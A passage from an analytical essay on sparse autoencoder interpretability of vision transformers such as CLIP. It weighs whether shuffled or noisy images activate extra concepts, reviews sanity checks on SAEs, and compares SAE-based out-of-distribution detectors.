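| Convolutional network with basic training (ResNet50) | 83.2% | 27.6% |

CLIP closely matched people, but these were easy images. Burgert and colleagues mostly chose photographs that another ResNet50 had classified with high confidence, and telling 16 categories apart is much easier than choosing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. This probably helps explain why people did so well here, whereas Qin and colleagues describe their shuffled images as largely unrecognisable to humans. CLIP's accuracy in the Mila experiment was presumably lower than in the table. Still, the comparison shows that CLIP can often identify the object in a photograph cut into 36 pieces, between the 16 and 64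 pieces of the two finer shuffles.

Evidence for imposed meaning would have to show that the extra features stand for things absent from the photograph. L0 can't show this because it counts features without identifying them. The extra features could just as well represent edges and textures. *When Semantics Regulate* (2025), a study on detecting AI-generated pictures, offers a little support for that alternative. Its researchers fine-tuned CLIP on shuffled images and concluded that shuffling evens out differences in what the images depict and steers the model towards local traces of how an image was made. But fine-tuning changes the model, so this may not apply to the unmodified CLIP that the Mila group used.

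### A dictionary fitted to intact photographs

The rise could also come from the SAE, which learned its directions from the activations of intact photographs. If shuffling moves a token's vector to a place that a few directions can't describe well, the SAE may need more of them, whether or not CLIP represents anything more. The earlier two-number example showed this.

The same team describes this mechanism in a later paper about language models, *At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026). For an atypical input, they write, "the SAE tends to recruit more concepts", often ones that are rarely active. They treat the number of features as a kind of description length, so an unusual activation takes more features to describe, much as an unusual event takes more words. Yet the paper's abstract attributes the extra concepts to the language model itself and calls them "spurious".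 Both accounts can be true, but the SAE could need more features to describe an unusual activation even if the language model isn't using extra concepts.

Their best-controlled experiment used a small version of GPT-2 that they had trained from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories generated by GPT-4 that should contain no typos. The model read the stories character by character, so a typo couldn't change how a word was split into tokens. As the researchers put one typo into a growing share of the words, the number of different features active over a passage rose almost linearly. With a typo in every word, it was nearly 30% higher at layer 6. This confirms that unfamiliar input raises the count, but it doesn't show whether the language model or the SAE is responsible, because the team had trained both on the same clean stories.

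*At the Edge of Understanding* also reports that accuracy falls as the number of features rises. Typos in 5% of the words lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized language model, from 66.7% to 51.0% on a broad multiple-choice exam, while the number of active features at layer 19 rose. The typos caused both changes, so the two can occur together even if the extra features cause no errors.

Reconstruction error would help separate the model's contribution from the SAE's. The 2026 paper predicts that unfamiliar activations should be harder to reconstruct and need more features, and it combines the two quantities in one score. Suresh and colleagues report that the image SAEs have 99% explained variance on intact photographs but give no figure for shuffled ones. A clear drop in explained variance would suggest that the SAEs were working outside the range they were trained for.

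A stronger test would be to train a new SAE on shuffled photographs, with the same settings, and compare its L0 for shuffled and intact images. If intact photographs now had the higher L0, the rise would depend on which images the SAE was trained on. If shuffled images still had the higher L0, the cause would more likely lie in CLIP's activations. The team had already trained SAEs on noise, so this would have been little extra work.

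### Seams inside the tokens

Shuffling also damages individual tokens, because none of the block sizes lines up with CLIP's 32-pixel patches. A patch that crosses a block boundary contains pieces of two or four unrelated parts of the picture. The resulting edges and mixed content could activate extra features even if the model doesn't respond to the scrambled layout.

With 112-pixel blocks, one vertical and one horizontal seam run through the middle of the picture, and they meet in the central patch. The smaller blocks add more seams:

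| Block size | Patches with no seam | With one seam | With two crossing seams | Rise in L0 at layer 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 112 pixels | 36 | 12 | 1 | 7.8 |
| 56 pixels | 16 | 24 | 9 | 21.1 |
| 28 pixels | 0 | 0 | 49 | 38.0 |

The number of damaged patches increases along with L0, and a simple calculation goes a step further. Suppose that a patch without a seam gains no features, a patch with one seam gains a features, and a patch with two gains b. Leaving out the class token, the finest and coarsest shuffles give

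b = 38.0

(12a + b) / 49 = 7.8

which makes a about 29. The prediction for 56-pixel blocks is then

(24a + 9b) / 49 ≈ 21.1

This equals the measured rise.

The exact match is partly luck. Two blocks that were neighbours in the photograph sometimes end up side by side again, leaving no visible seam between them. With only four blocks, this happens at about one boundary in six. Allowing for it raises a to about 35 and the prediction to about 23, which is close but not exact. The calculation also assumes that every seam has the same effect, although some seams between 28-pixel blocks cut only four pixels off the edge of a patch.

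Three points that rise together cannot show which explanation is right. Finer shuffling creates more seams, but it also creates more disorder and makes the activations less familiar, so all three explanations predict the same order. Two observations are also evidence against seams being the only cause. First, a seam is present in the patch from the start, so its effect should be visible at layer 1, but L0 rises by only 0.7 there. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the counts at the first three layers hardly vary for any input. Second, the rise is much larger in Pythia, where shuffling words leaves each word intact and so creates no equivalent of a seam.

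There is independent evidence that seams affect vision transformers. Naseer and colleagues tested models that divide an image into a 14 by 14 grid of patches. They cut photographs into grids of various sizes and shuffled the pieces. Accuracy was highest when the pieces coincided with the model's patches, because shuffling then changes only the patches' positions, not their contents. When parts of the picture were blacked out, the models also performed much better if the black squares were multiples of the patch size.

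Qin and colleagues avoided the problem by using only block sizes that were multiples of the patch size. They point out that when each block is a single patch, shuffling the image is the same as shuffling the position vectors. Each token keeps its original content but gets the wrong position vector.

The same precaution would sharply test the Mila result. Blocks of 32 pixels cut a photograph into 49 pieces, between the 16 and 64 pieces of the two finer shuffles. L0 at layer 6 should therefore rise by between 21 and 38 if disorder drives the increase, but hardly change if seams do. Another test would be to create seams without moving any block, by rotating each 28-pixel block in place, a method that Burgert and colleagues use alongside shuffling. A rise close to 38 would then point to the seams.

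## Checks on the measuring tool

Both image experiments analyze CLIP with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), so their results depend on what SAEs pick up. An SAE finds features in any collection of vectors, and a researcher can name almost any feature. Several teams have therefore tested SAEs in cases where there are no learned features to find or where the right answer is known. Most of this work was on language models, but some of the checks now exist for vision transformers too.

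### Features from networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Thomas Heap and three colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of the models:

| Version | Weights | Input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained | As published | Normal word vectors |
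| Step 0 | As they were before training began | Untrained word vectors |
| Re-randomised | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix | Random word vectors, fixed for each word |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | The same | Trained word vectors |
| Control | As published | A fresh random vector at every position |

The check used top-k SAEs with 32 active features per token and scored 100 features from each. A larger language model wrote a description of each feature from the passages that activated it most. The model was then given other passages with some words marked, and used the description to judge whether those words activated the feature.

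In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. Reconstruction quality was also broadly similar for the two versions. The gap was wider in the smallest models, which fits earlier work where such scores separated trained one-layer transformers from random ones.

Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread across distinct words, using entropy, which is low if a single word accounts for nearly all of the activation. Entropy rose with depth in trained models but stayed low in random ones, whose features mostly responded to one or a few words. One feature of an untrained model responded to "trainers" whether the word meant tennis coaches, training devices or running shoes. Only the trained models had many features that responded to a variety of words and still matched their descriptions.

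The vision counterpart of a single-word feature would be a feature for a colour or a simple texture. An untrained vision transformer could plausibly have a feature for large areas of blue, and its 16 top photographs might all show sharks. The feature would then pass the Mila group's purity test even though the network had learned nothing about sharks. Running that test on CLIP with random weights would show how often this happens. This is a more serious worry for the dishrag and grass features in the early layers than for the jack-o'-lantern and elephant features in the last layer, because jack-o'-lanterns and elephants are harder to pick out by colour or texture.

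The control is also the closest text equivalent of the Mila noise experiment, since it feeds random input to a trained transformer and trains an SAE on the resulting activations. Its features inevitably had no usable descriptions, because the describing model was given words that Pythia had never received. Suresh and colleagues got recognisable names because they switched from noise to photographs when naming the features. The control's activations were often much harder to reconstruct than those for real text. If the same is true of CLIP, SAEs with a fixed number of features would represent noise images less well than photographs.

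### Recovering directions that are known in advance

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built artificial activations, each a sum of about 20 of those directions. They then trained four kinds of SAE with 3,200 features, about 20 of them active at a time, to match how the activations were built.

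When all the directions were equally common, a top-k SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The other three kinds recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. One of them, BatchTopK, which applies the limit on active features to a whole batch instead of each token, found 3 of the 3,200 directions. The team then made some directions much more common than others, as in real models. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but the top-k SAE recovered 43% of the directions, while the others recovered only 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones.

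The 99% explained variance of the Mila group's image SAEs is therefore weak evidence that these SAEs found directions CLIP uses. This test didn't include SAEs with an L1 penalty, the kind the Mila group trained. Heap and colleagues tested that kind on an easier problem, with 512 directions in 256 dimensions and about five active at a time. Those SAEs recovered the directions almost perfectly, but only with enough features and a penalty weight in a middle range. Most of the Mila group's image SAEs had near-zero penalties, so it is doubtful that they were in such a range.

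### Random directions in place of learned ones

The same paper tests SAEs on real language models, where the true directions are unknown, by comparing them with partly random SAEs. In two variants, Korznikov and colleagues froze one part of the SAE at random values and trained the other. The frozen part was either the encoder, which determines when a feature is active, or the decoder, which holds the directions. In a third variant, called "soft-frozen", each decoder direction could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

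These are their results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, with 160 active features:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Probing measures how accurately the single best feature identifies something about a text, such as its sentiment, where chance accuracy is 0.5. Editing tests whether changing features can make the model's output put Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language Parisians speak. The editing score averages success on the targeted fact and preservation of the others.

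The team also scored automatic descriptions of the features, much as Heap and colleagues did. Descriptions of the fully trained SAE's features predicted when those features were active with 90% accuracy, compared with 88% for the soft-frozen SAE and 50% for guessing.

The paper's abstract compares the trained SAE with the best random variant for each measure, and no single variant matches it on all of them. Across three model layers and two SAE designs, the trained SAE explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. It was also significantly better in 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

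The soft-frozen SAE is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point has a perpendicular component of length 0.6 (since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1), which training can point anywhere. Each direction can therefore reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any concept, while two unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Raising the minimum cosine from 0.8 to 0.95 shrinks the free component to 0.31, but the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. Fairly small adjustments therefore seem to be enough to reach similar scores.

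The fully random decoder is a better comparison for the noise experiment. Its features did well on probing, which depends on when a feature is active and therefore on the trained encoder. They did much worse on editing, which also depends on the feature directions. An edit that changes nothing would presumably score about 0.5, because it would fail on the targeted fact and preserve all the others. If so, the random directions, which scored 0.55, barely edited the model.

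This suggests that a feature's name is weaker evidence than a successful steering test. However, the editing test is only loosely comparable to the Mila group's steering test, because it changes many features together, while the steering test adds a single direction.

Korznikov and colleagues also ran a small test on CLIP ViT-B/32, the design that the Mila group used. They compared existing SAEs for layers 3, 5, 7 and 9 with SAEs that had entirely random weights, looking at ImageNet pictures that activated rarely active features at four different strengths. Some trained features at layers 3 and 9 were clearly more coherent than the random ones, but many at layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. They judged this by eye, so it is only suggestive. Still, layers 5 and 7 are on either side of the large rise in active features under shuffling, and the ambiguity makes it harder to say what the extra features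 there represent.

### A second training run

As the Mila group found with noise, two training runs can produce different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much the dictionaries overlap for language models. Because features have no natural order, they used an algorithm that pairs each feature in one SAE with exactly one in the other and maximizes the pairs' total similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched it to the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

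For SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared. For smaller SAEs on Pythia-160m, the figure was 42%. About 35% of the features in a typical one of these smaller SAEs were missing from all of the other eight. Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in another SAE responded to fragments of longer words.

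SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent than top-k SAEs, which is mildly reassuring for the Mila results. But the overlap fell with larger dictionaries and, in top-k SAEs, with more active features. The Mila group's image SAEs are large and dense, so the language results are not a firm basis for predicting their consistency.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, ran a more demanding version of this check on vision transformers, again using SAEs with an L1 penalty. Li removed a feature from every token at one layer, let the later layers run, and recorded the change δ in the encoder's output. Li then did the same with the feature's partner from another SAE, which gave a change δ′. The pair passed if

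Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖² ≤ 0.25

with both sums taken over the same images. A partner that changes the output in the same direction but only half as much just passes. Li tested 2,560 pairs in each of three settings, using DINOv2 and SigLIP, a model trained on images and captions like CLIP:

| Encoder and layer | Features in the SAE | Active per token | Pairs that passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 12% |
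| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 70% |

A second training run therefore reproduces the effects of many vision features, which is good evidence that these features are more than accidents of one SAE. The failures don't seem to come mainly from features that split in two, because the number of passing pairs hardly changed when Li replaced the single partner with a combination of up to eight features.

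Almost nothing passed in the control settings, but one of the controls was a very weak test. It paired learned features with features with random directions, and none of the 3,200 pairs in each setting passed. Li's formula for the difference between two features at the edited layer explains why. The smallest possible error is 1 − c², where c is the cosine between their directions, so an error of 0.25 requires a cosine of at least 0.87. The best match among 6,144 random directions in 768 dimensions has a cosine of only about 0.15.

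In a second, more informative control, Li trained SAEs on artificial tokens whose numbers had the same correlations as those of real tokens but no other structure. At most one of 2,560 pairs passed, so the trained features must reflect more than those correlations.

The settings with more active features had fewer passing pairs. These settings also differ in other ways, so density may not be the cause, but the Mila group's image SAEs are denser than those in any of the settings. Li's SAEs were trained on only 4,000 images, and Paulo and Belrose found that longer training increases overlap, so better-trained SAEs might exceed 12%. Li had planned to check whether passing features also keep their names, but the available object labels covered too few features.

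If one SAE has an "elephant" feature that is active on noise and another does not, the claim that noise invokes the concept of an elephant is as much about the particular SAE as about CLIP. Li's method could test this directly. A researcher could pair the features of an SAE trained on noise with those of one trained on photographs, then remove each feature in a pair separately from CLIP's activations on photographs of elephants. If both removals changed CLIP's output in the same way, the noise-derived feature's label would be much better supported.

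### Where a vision feature fires and what causes it

A feature can recur in every SAE and still get the wrong description. One example is Han, Kim and Kwak's "Despair" feature, whose cause lay outside the patch where it was most active. Another feature fires on what looks like an open mouth but also needs the eyes and nose, so they call it a "roaring face" feature.

They tested their tracing method by rebuilding images patch by patch. Starting from a blank image, they inserted patches of the original in order of importance and recorded how quickly the feature's activation returned. They ranked the patches in two ways, first by how active the feature was at each patch and then by the causes their method had identified. The causal ranking restored the activation faster across the layers they tested. The gain was modest for ordinary features, whose active patches already contained the relevant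 object.

Most features were of this ordinary kind. The few mismatches before layer 9 involved only the class token, while those in later layers included features for ideas such as "knight in armour" or "three". The insertion test shows the model a few patches on a blank background, which is itself a distorted image, so features may respond to the blank areas or the edges. This problem affects both orderings, so the comparison is still fair.

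The Mila group's names are less prone to this mistake because they come from the labels of whole photographs, not from the most active patch. The mismatch matters more for explaining why a feature is active on a particular patch of static. The "roaring face" example suggests a test for shuffled photographs. Shuffling that separates the eyes from the nose should weaken a feature that needs them in their usual arrangement, but not one that only needs both to be present.

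### The vision model's own training

SAE results can also depend on how the vision model was trained. *Weight Decay Shapes Representation Geometry*, an ICML 2026 paper, compares 64 very small vision transformers trained with different settings on traffic signs. Weight decay, which pulls a network's weights towards zero during training, influenced the SAEs more than any other setting. When it was below about 0.01, the SAEs kept reusing the same small set of features, while above that they used a diverse set. Two models with the same architecture might therefore give quite different counts of active concepts on the same distorted images. The Mila group's image results come from a single copy of CLIP, so they may not hold for vision transformers in general.

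In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) fitted an SAE at each layer and checkpoint to follow class-token features through training. Early in training, features often moved between layers, more often to an earlier one than a deeper one. They later settled, sooner and more firmly in the deeper layers. Because the images are the same at every checkpoint, these patterns suggest that the features reflect what the network has learned as well as what is in the images. The team still calls them "candidate" features, since an SAE feature may be unstable or mix several concepts.

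In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) make a related objection about language models. They argue that the usual way of naming features assumes every feature has a meaning and overlooks the roles some features have because of how SAEs are trained. The Mila group's procedure could give a name even to a feature that mainly reduces reconstruction error.

### Prediction without the right units

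Some evidence also supports vision SAEs. *SALVE* (2025) reports that features in a ViT-B/16 were strongly class-specific. Maps of the pixels that contributed to two of these features, for churches and English springer spaniels, highlighted the building and the dog. The images were ordinary photographs, so the result supports the features' names but doesn't show that the names still apply to static.

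Paulo and Belrose also defend SAEs on practical grounds. They suggest treating the features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of a model's activations, without assuming that they are the units the model itself uses. A feature can be a good predictor of errors even if it is not one of those units. For example, a feature that appears in only one of nine SAEs could still be active mainly on images that CLIP misclassifies, and a user who kept that SAE could rely on the feature as a warning.

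Error prediction can therefore be tested without knowing whether the "elephant" feature really represents elephants, using images that weren't used to choose the feature and a record of which ones the model got wrong. A random dictionary is still a useful comparison, because the random decoder in Gemma came within three percentage points of the trained SAE on probing. If random directions predicted CLIP's errors equally well, the concept names would add nothing to the prediction.

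## Which concepts fire on corrupted photographs and unfamiliar objects

Two shift detectors from 2026 show in more detail which features are active on unusual images. Both use top-k SAEs, so they can distinguish these images from ordinary ones only by which features are active and how strongly, not by how many. Their tests also cover a wider range of images than shuffled photographs. SAID's test images include blurred and noisy pictures and artistic renditions, and the tests for both detectors include sharp photographs of things that ImageNet has no label for.

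### Comparing an image with its class average

SAID (Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Detection) works on a ViT-B/16 trained to classify ImageNet images. It uses four sparse autoencoders (SAEs), each with 2,048 features and trained at a different depth in the network. The two shallower SAEs keep 128 features active, and the two deeper ones keep 384. SAID also stores the average feature vector of each ImageNet class's photographs at each depth.

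The network first gives a new image x a label ŷ. SAID then compares the image's features with the stored averages for that label:

score(x) = (1/4) Σ cos(f_l(x), m_l,ŷ), summed over the four depths l

Here f_l(x) is the image's feature vector at depth l and m_l,ŷ is the average for class ŷ. A low score marks the image as unusual. Suppose the only features were "fur", "ears" and "metal", and the average for "dog" were (4, 3, 0). An image with features (2, 1.5, 0) has a cosine of 1, since cosine similarity ignores overall strength. An image with features (4, 0, 3), which has fur and metal but no ears, has a cosine of 0.64.

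The developers compared SAID with several older detectors, including RMDS (relative Mahalanobis distance), which uses no SAE. RMDS measures how far the model's ordinary activations lie from the class averages, allowing for how much those activations usually vary. These are the AUROCs for shift detection on eight sets of unfamiliar images:

| Unfamiliar images | SAID | RMDS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SSB-Hard (objects close to ImageNet classes) | 72.6% | 72.6% |
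| NINCO (objects close to ImageNet classes) | 87.3% | 87.2% |
| iNaturalist (wild species) | 96.4% | 96.1% |
| OpenImage-O (assorted photographs) | 92.9% | 92.2% |
| Textures | 95.3% | 89.3% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 98.6% | 91.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes) | 98.2% | 91.9% |
| COVID (chest X-rays) | 98.1% | 91.6% |

SAID averages 92.4% and RMDS 89.0%, but nearly all of that difference comes from the last four sets. On the first four, the two detectors are within 0.7 points of each other. Digits and X-rays differ from ImageNet in overall appearance as well as subject, so a detector can identify them without using anything like a "dog" feature. When an unfamiliar object appears in an otherwise ordinary photograph, SAID's concept features work little better than the ordinary activations RMDS uses.

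SAID also doesn't need a large dictionary. Its results barely improved beyond 1,024 features, which is not many more than the 768 numbers in a token. They did improve with more active features, up to about 448. It is hard to tell how much of SAID's success comes from the learned concepts and how much from using several layers. Applying its score to raw activations, or to an SAE with random directions like those that Korznikov and colleagues used for language models, would help separate the two.

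### Blur is easiest to detect in the earlier layers

The developers also tested SAID on three sets of images that show familiar objects with an altered appearance. ImageNet-C adds blur, noise and weather effects, ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions, and ImageNet-ES varies the lighting and camera settings. SAID again had the highest average AUROC of the methods they compared.

The most informative layer depended on the kind of change. Corrupted photographs and textures were easiest to detect in the earlier layers, while artistic renditions and the unfamiliar objects in NINCO were easiest to detect in the last one. This makes sense because blur and noise alter the fine detail that early layers respond to, while a cartoon dog differs from a photographed dog in ways that still matter when the network identifies the object. SAID's developers conclude that detectors limited to the last layer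 discard useful information about corrupted images. *Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) similarly reports that the intermediate layers of pre-trained models contain rich and varied signals of a shift in the data.

Information that the last layer discards may not help predict errors. ViT-B/16 computes its label from the class token after the last layer, so image damage that doesn't affect that token cannot change the label. In a classifier that handles blur well, blurred and sharp photographs of dogs should produce different activations in the early layers but similar ones in the last. An error detector based on the early layers could then flag many photographs that the model labels correctly.

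### Do the strongest concepts fit the picture?

SAID's score doesn't depend on what the features represent, so its developers separately tested whether the features match the image's content.

They named each feature by giving a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, the nine images that activated the feature most. The names could be as specific as giant pandas or as loose as a mesh-like pattern. They then drew three samples:

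- 200 ordinary ImageNet photographs from 40 classes
- 200 images of unfamiliar things
- 200 corrupted or restyled images of familiar things

For each image, they took the names of the three strongest features at each of the four depths, twelve in all. They gave the image and the names to GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, with instructions to judge whether each name could apply to the image and to reject only those that clearly didn't fit.

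The developers report concept agreement, the share of names that fit the image, and layer agreement, the share of layers where at least one of the three names fits. Layer agreement is much easier to achieve. If each name independently had a 50% chance of fitting, concept agreement would be 50% but layer agreement would be 87.5%.

Concept agreement was lower for both groups of shifted images than for ordinary photographs, and the gap was wider in the later layers. Unlike the counts from the shuffling experiment, this test can detect features for things that are absent from the image, and it detected them more often in unusual images. This supports the idea that distorted input activates the wrong concepts, though the strength of the support differs between the two groups.

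Some disagreement is unavoidable when an image shows something unfamiliar. The SAEs learned their features from ImageNet, and a top-k SAE always has three strongest features, whatever the image. If the dictionary has no feature for a chest X-ray, the strongest features have to be wrong or very general.

The corrupted and restyled images are more informative, because the dictionary should contain suitable features for them. But GPT-5.5 judged the feature names against the altered images. If GPT-5.5 couldn't recognize a heavily blurred dog but ViT-B/16's dog feature was still active, GPT-5.5 would count a correct concept as a mismatch. It could also count a wrong concept as a match, for example if a fogged photograph activated a feature named after hazy grey surfaces. An easy fix for ImageNet-C is to show GPT-5.5 the clean originals.

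The sample also mixes corrupted photographs with artistic renditions. If the developers drew equally from the three test sets, only about 67 of the 200 images came from ImageNet-C, and about as many were renditions. SAID found the renditions easiest to detect in the last layer, and the agreement gap was also widest in the later layers. So the renditions may account for much of the late gap, with blur and noise contributing less. The feature names could also contribute, because later features tend to have more abstract ones. A "yellow" feature can fit a ruined photograph of a canary when a "songbird" feature no longer seems to. The developers add that a mismatch in a late layer may result from differences that arose in earlier layers.

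Some evidence suggests that features keep useful content when an image's appearance changes. Olson and colleagues report that SAE features improve out-of-distribution generalisation in vision models. If most of the features active on altered images were wrong, they should help little. Lower agreement probably means that more of the strongest features are wrong, but still a minority.

The test's main limitation for predicting errors is that it doesn't separate the images ViT-B/16 labelled correctly from those it misclassified. Suppose that 80% of concept names fit on correctly labelled images and 40% on misclassified ones, whether or not the image is corrupted (these percentages are invented). If the model labels 81% of ordinary photographs correctly and 50% of corrupted ones, agreement would be 72% for ordinary photographs and 60% for corrupted ones. The gap would then come entirely from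 errors, and concept agreement would be a helpful warning sign. If corruption instead lowered agreement equally for correctly and incorrectly labelled images, the same gap would be related to errors only because corrupted images produce more of them. The developers had the images, labels and judgements, so they could have split the results this way with almost no extra work.

### Unfamiliar objects with a familiar label

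An ImageNet classifier assigns an ImageNet label even to a wild plant that belongs to no ImageNet class. In *Sparsity as a Key*, Oh, Shin and Kim (2026) studied which features are active when this happens. They trained a top-k SAE on the class token of ViT-B/16, using the ImageNet training photographs. The SAE has 7,680 features, of which 128 are active for each image. They averaged each feature's activation over all the training photographs of a class and called the set of averages a class activation profile. The features with the highest averages are the class's core features.

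In one example, unfamiliar images from iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of wild species, activated many of the 20 strongest core features of "plant pot" when the model gave them that label. They left the core features of "rosehip", an unrelated class, close to zero. Oh and colleagues found this pattern across all 1,000 classes and with several collections of unfamiliar images. The activation was weaker and more even than on real members of the class, without the sharp peak at the strongest few features that ordinary photographs produce.

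The core features of "plant pot" are simply those that tend to be strong on photographs of plant pots. They might represent leaves or terracotta, or nothing that has a name. Oh and colleagues did not examine what individual features represent and left that for later work. Core features in this sense are therefore not quite the same as the concept features of the earlier experiments.

The profiles do reflect meaning at the level of classes. Those for "Eskimo dog" and "Siberian husky" have a cosine similarity of 0.94, compared with 0.03 for "Shih-Tzu" and "passenger car". This high similarity between related classes is more informative than the low overlap Oh and colleagues found when they compared the top 5% of features for each class. They concluded that the SAE had separated the classes because most pairs shared almost no features, but two random sets of 384 features out of 7,680 would also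 share only about 19, a Jaccard index of 2.6%.

### How much of the alignment follows from the label?

Oh and colleagues attribute the wrong label to the partial activation of core features. In their account, the model calls an unfamiliar plant a plant pot because the plant activates plant-pot features. A simpler reason to expect the same pattern is that they sorted the unfamiliar images by the label the model had given them, and the model computes that label from the same token that the SAE describes.

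With x for the class token, the model's score for class c is a weighted sum, w_c · x plus a constant. Replacing x by the SAE's reconstruction gives

score_c ≈ Σ fᵢ(x) (w_c · dᵢ) + constant

An image can get the label "plant pot" only if its active features raise the plant-pot score above all the others. (This leaves out a rescaling step before the classifier, which doesn't affect the argument.) The core features are those that are strong on photographs of plant pots. The model labels most of these photographs correctly, so the core features will tend to be the ones that raise the plant-pot score. Selecting images with the label "plant pot" therefore mostly selects images that activate plant-pot features, and the "rosehip" features are probably less active on them.

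The lower strength is also to be expected, at least in part. The model gives an image the label of whichever of the 1,000 classes scores highest. A photograph of an actual plant pot usually scores much higher for that class than for any other, but an unfamiliar plant can get the same label with a modest score if no other class scores higher.

The method of comparison could partly explain even the flatter shape. The plots rank the features by their average on the class's own photographs, so the class's curve must start at its highest point. The features may rank in a different order on the unfamiliar images, and averaging over a varied group of images smooths out the peaks. This can't be the whole explanation, because a score based on the shape also works on single images, as the benchmark results below show.

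Testing sharp photographs of familiar objects that the model mistakes for plant pots would show whether the weak profile is specific to unfamiliar objects or common to mislabeled images. Removing the core features from an unfamiliar image's class token would show whether the label depends on them. *When Confidence Lacks Concepts* (Chhetri, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) applies a related test to medical images, intervening on concepts instead of only recording which ones are active. It learns class-specific concept vectors with SAEs, perturbs the model's representation along them, and uses the stability of the prediction to detect unfamiliar input.

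### Measuring the shape of a profile

To turn the difference in shape into a score, Oh and colleagues take the 15% of features that are strongest in the profile of the predicted class. They divide the image's activations on these features by their sum, which gives a list of shares P, and do the same for the class profile to get Q. The score is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two lists, a standard measure of how far one set of shares departs from another:

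D = Σ Pᵢ ln(Pᵢ / Qᵢ)

It is zero when the shares are identical and grows as they move apart. Here are some invented images with only three core features, compared with a class profile of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1):

| Image | Shares P | Score D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Close to the profile | 0.55, 0.33, 0.12 | 0.005 |
| Flatter than the profile | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.167 |
| Weakest feature missing | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.105 |
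| Strongest feature missing | 0, 0.75, 0.25 | 0.916 |

Because of the division, the score doesn't depend on overall activation strength. An image that activates every core feature at a tenth of the usual level still gets a perfect score of zero. Oh and colleagues found that unfamiliar objects activate core features more weakly, but their detector doesn't use this difference directly.

Missing features matter more than the word "shape" suggests. Fifteen percent of 7,680 is 1,152 core features, but only 128 features are active for any image, so at least 1,024 of the core features are always at zero. Let q be the share of the class profile that falls on the features active in the image, and let Q′ be the profile restricted to those features and rescaled to sum to one. The score then splits into two parts:

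D = Σ Pᵢ ln(Pᵢ / Q′ᵢ) − ln q

An image whose active features cover 80% of the class profile scores at least 0.22 even if their proportions match perfectly, and one that covers 50% scores at least 0.69. Much of the score may therefore reflect which of the usual features are absent. The formula leaves out active features outside the core set. If a picture activated a few plant-pot features and a hundred unrelated ones, the unrelated ones would affect the score only by taking up places among the 128.

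Oh and colleagues tested the score on five collections of unfamiliar images. Its average AUROC was 87.26%, slightly below the 87.60% of RMDS, the strongest competing method in their main comparison. They put more weight on the false positive rate, which is the share of unfamiliar images that a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ordinary photographs. Their score had the lower rate, at 40.96% against 43.40% for RMDS. The rate varied greatly between collections, from 18% on the wild species in iNaturalist to 82% on SSB-Hard, whose objects are close to ImageNet classes.

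The lead over RMDS is not very secure. Oh and colleagues chose the dictionary size and the number of active features partly for their results on the same collections, which may account for some of the 2.4 points. Their supplement also includes MDS++, a newer distance method that doesn't use an SAE. It averages an AUROC of 88.7% and a false positive rate of 39.5% over the five collections, both better than their own method's scores. When CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, replaced ImageNet, five of the older methods had a higher AUROC than theirs.

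SAID averages 88.9% on the same five collections, with a false positive rate of 38.8%. This is slightly better than MDS++, although the figures come from separate experiments and may not be directly comparable. Cosine similarity was the best way to compare an image with its class in SAID, but the worst in the SAE detector by Oh and colleagues, where it lowered the average AUROC from 87.3% to 81.4%. The two detectors' SAEs differ in size, sparsity and choice of layers, so this may be weak evidence about concept features in general.

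This kind of detector is likely to miss some ordinary misclassifications. The profiles of "Eskimo dog" and "Siberian husky" are nearly the same, so a husky that the model labels "Eskimo dog" could fit the wrong profile almost as well as the right one. The detector has a better chance of catching errors between unrelated classes, whose core features are very different.

### Fewer errors on blurred photographs, similar features

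If blur causes errors by activating the wrong concepts, then training that removes some of those errors should bring the features of blurred photographs closer to those of sharp ones. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (Gao, Agarwal and colleagues, MIT, 2026) reports evidence on this. "Adversarial" in the title refers to training on blurred and noisy images, not to attacks designed to fool a model.

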